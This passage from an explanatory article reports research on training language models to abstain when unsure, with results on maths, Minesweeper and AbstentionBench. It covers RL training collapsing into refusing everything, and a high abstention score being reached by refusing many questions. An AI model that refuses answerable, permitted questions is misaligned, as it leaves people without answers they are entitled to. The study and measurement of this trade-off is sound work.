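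Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on maths problems with this objective, adding one of five instructions to each problem. The instructions ranged from always attempting an answer (c = 0) to avoiding guesses (c = 0.8). On recent AIME competitions, the 4-billion-parameter model gave wrong answers 79.1% of the time under the first instruction and 8.9% under the last. Correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points, which is a very good trade if wrong answers do any real harm. If the model never abstained under the first instruction, then under the last it was right about 18% of the time and abstained about 73% of the time.

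Standard RL doesn't always collapse into refusing everything. Wei and colleagues' three-valued reward is equivalent to c = 0.5 after rescaling, and their Llama model refused about half the questions. GracefulRL also collapsed in the maze with c = 0.8 when it learned from 16 or 32 attempts at a time, but not from 64. It can learn to succeed only if some of the attempts succeed.

A model can also stop abstaining as training continues. The researchers tried standard RL as an alternative, keeping the reward for abstaining below the model's current success rate. The 4-billion-parameter model learned to abstain in about 30% of its replies during training, but after about 850 steps the rate suddenly fell below 0.5%. Abstaining still earned more than a wrong answer under four of the five instructions. A developer who checked the model at its peak and then kept training could have lost the refusals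 without changing the data or the rule for setting the reward.

Caution doesn't always reduce success. In Minesweeper, where a wrong move ends the game, the researchers treated avoiding mines until the turns ran out as a fallback. With the fallback reward c set to 0.5, their model won 77.4% of games and lost 6.0% by hitting a mine or making an invalid move. Without a fallback reward, it won 67.4% and lost 17.0% through these errors. Most of the errors came in the second half of the game, when a gamble was the model's best remaining chance of a reward.

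### Questions that only some models can answer

Arora and colleagues also tested the maths-trained model on 8,220 questions from AbstentionBench. Its average F1 for abstaining rose from 0.472 with a mildly bold instruction to 0.677 with the most cautious one, while an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model of the same size scored 0.590. This is some evidence that caution learned in mathematics carries over to other subjects, but a model can get a high F1 by refusing a lot. Since 44.7% of the questions were unanswerable, a model that abstained on every question would score about 0.62 if the datasets were pooled. The researchers averaged over datasets instead, which would change this figure somewhat. They also counted their own model as abstaining only when it replied exactly "I don't know", but used a language model to judge the instruction-tuned model's replies.

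They point out that AbstentionBench labels every question answerable or unanswerable, with no category for questions that have an answer the model can't find, such as a maths problem that is too hard for it. Their model learned to abstain on such problems, and the benchmark counts each of these abstentions as a mistake. A wrong guess would lower a model's accuracy but not its abstention score.

The missing label depends on the model, so a fixed dataset can't supply it. A tester could find it using Pan and colleagues' second pass, which repeats the refused questions without the option to refuse.

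Later training can also change the label. If the manufacturer trains its assistant on company files, the model may learn who supplied the pump in the 2016 version, and it should then answer that question. It should still refuse to name a replacement part when the customer hasn't given the error code. A drop in the overall refusal rate could mean that the model has learned more answers or that it has stopped refusing when information is missing, so the manufacturer would need to test the two kinds of question separately after each round of training.
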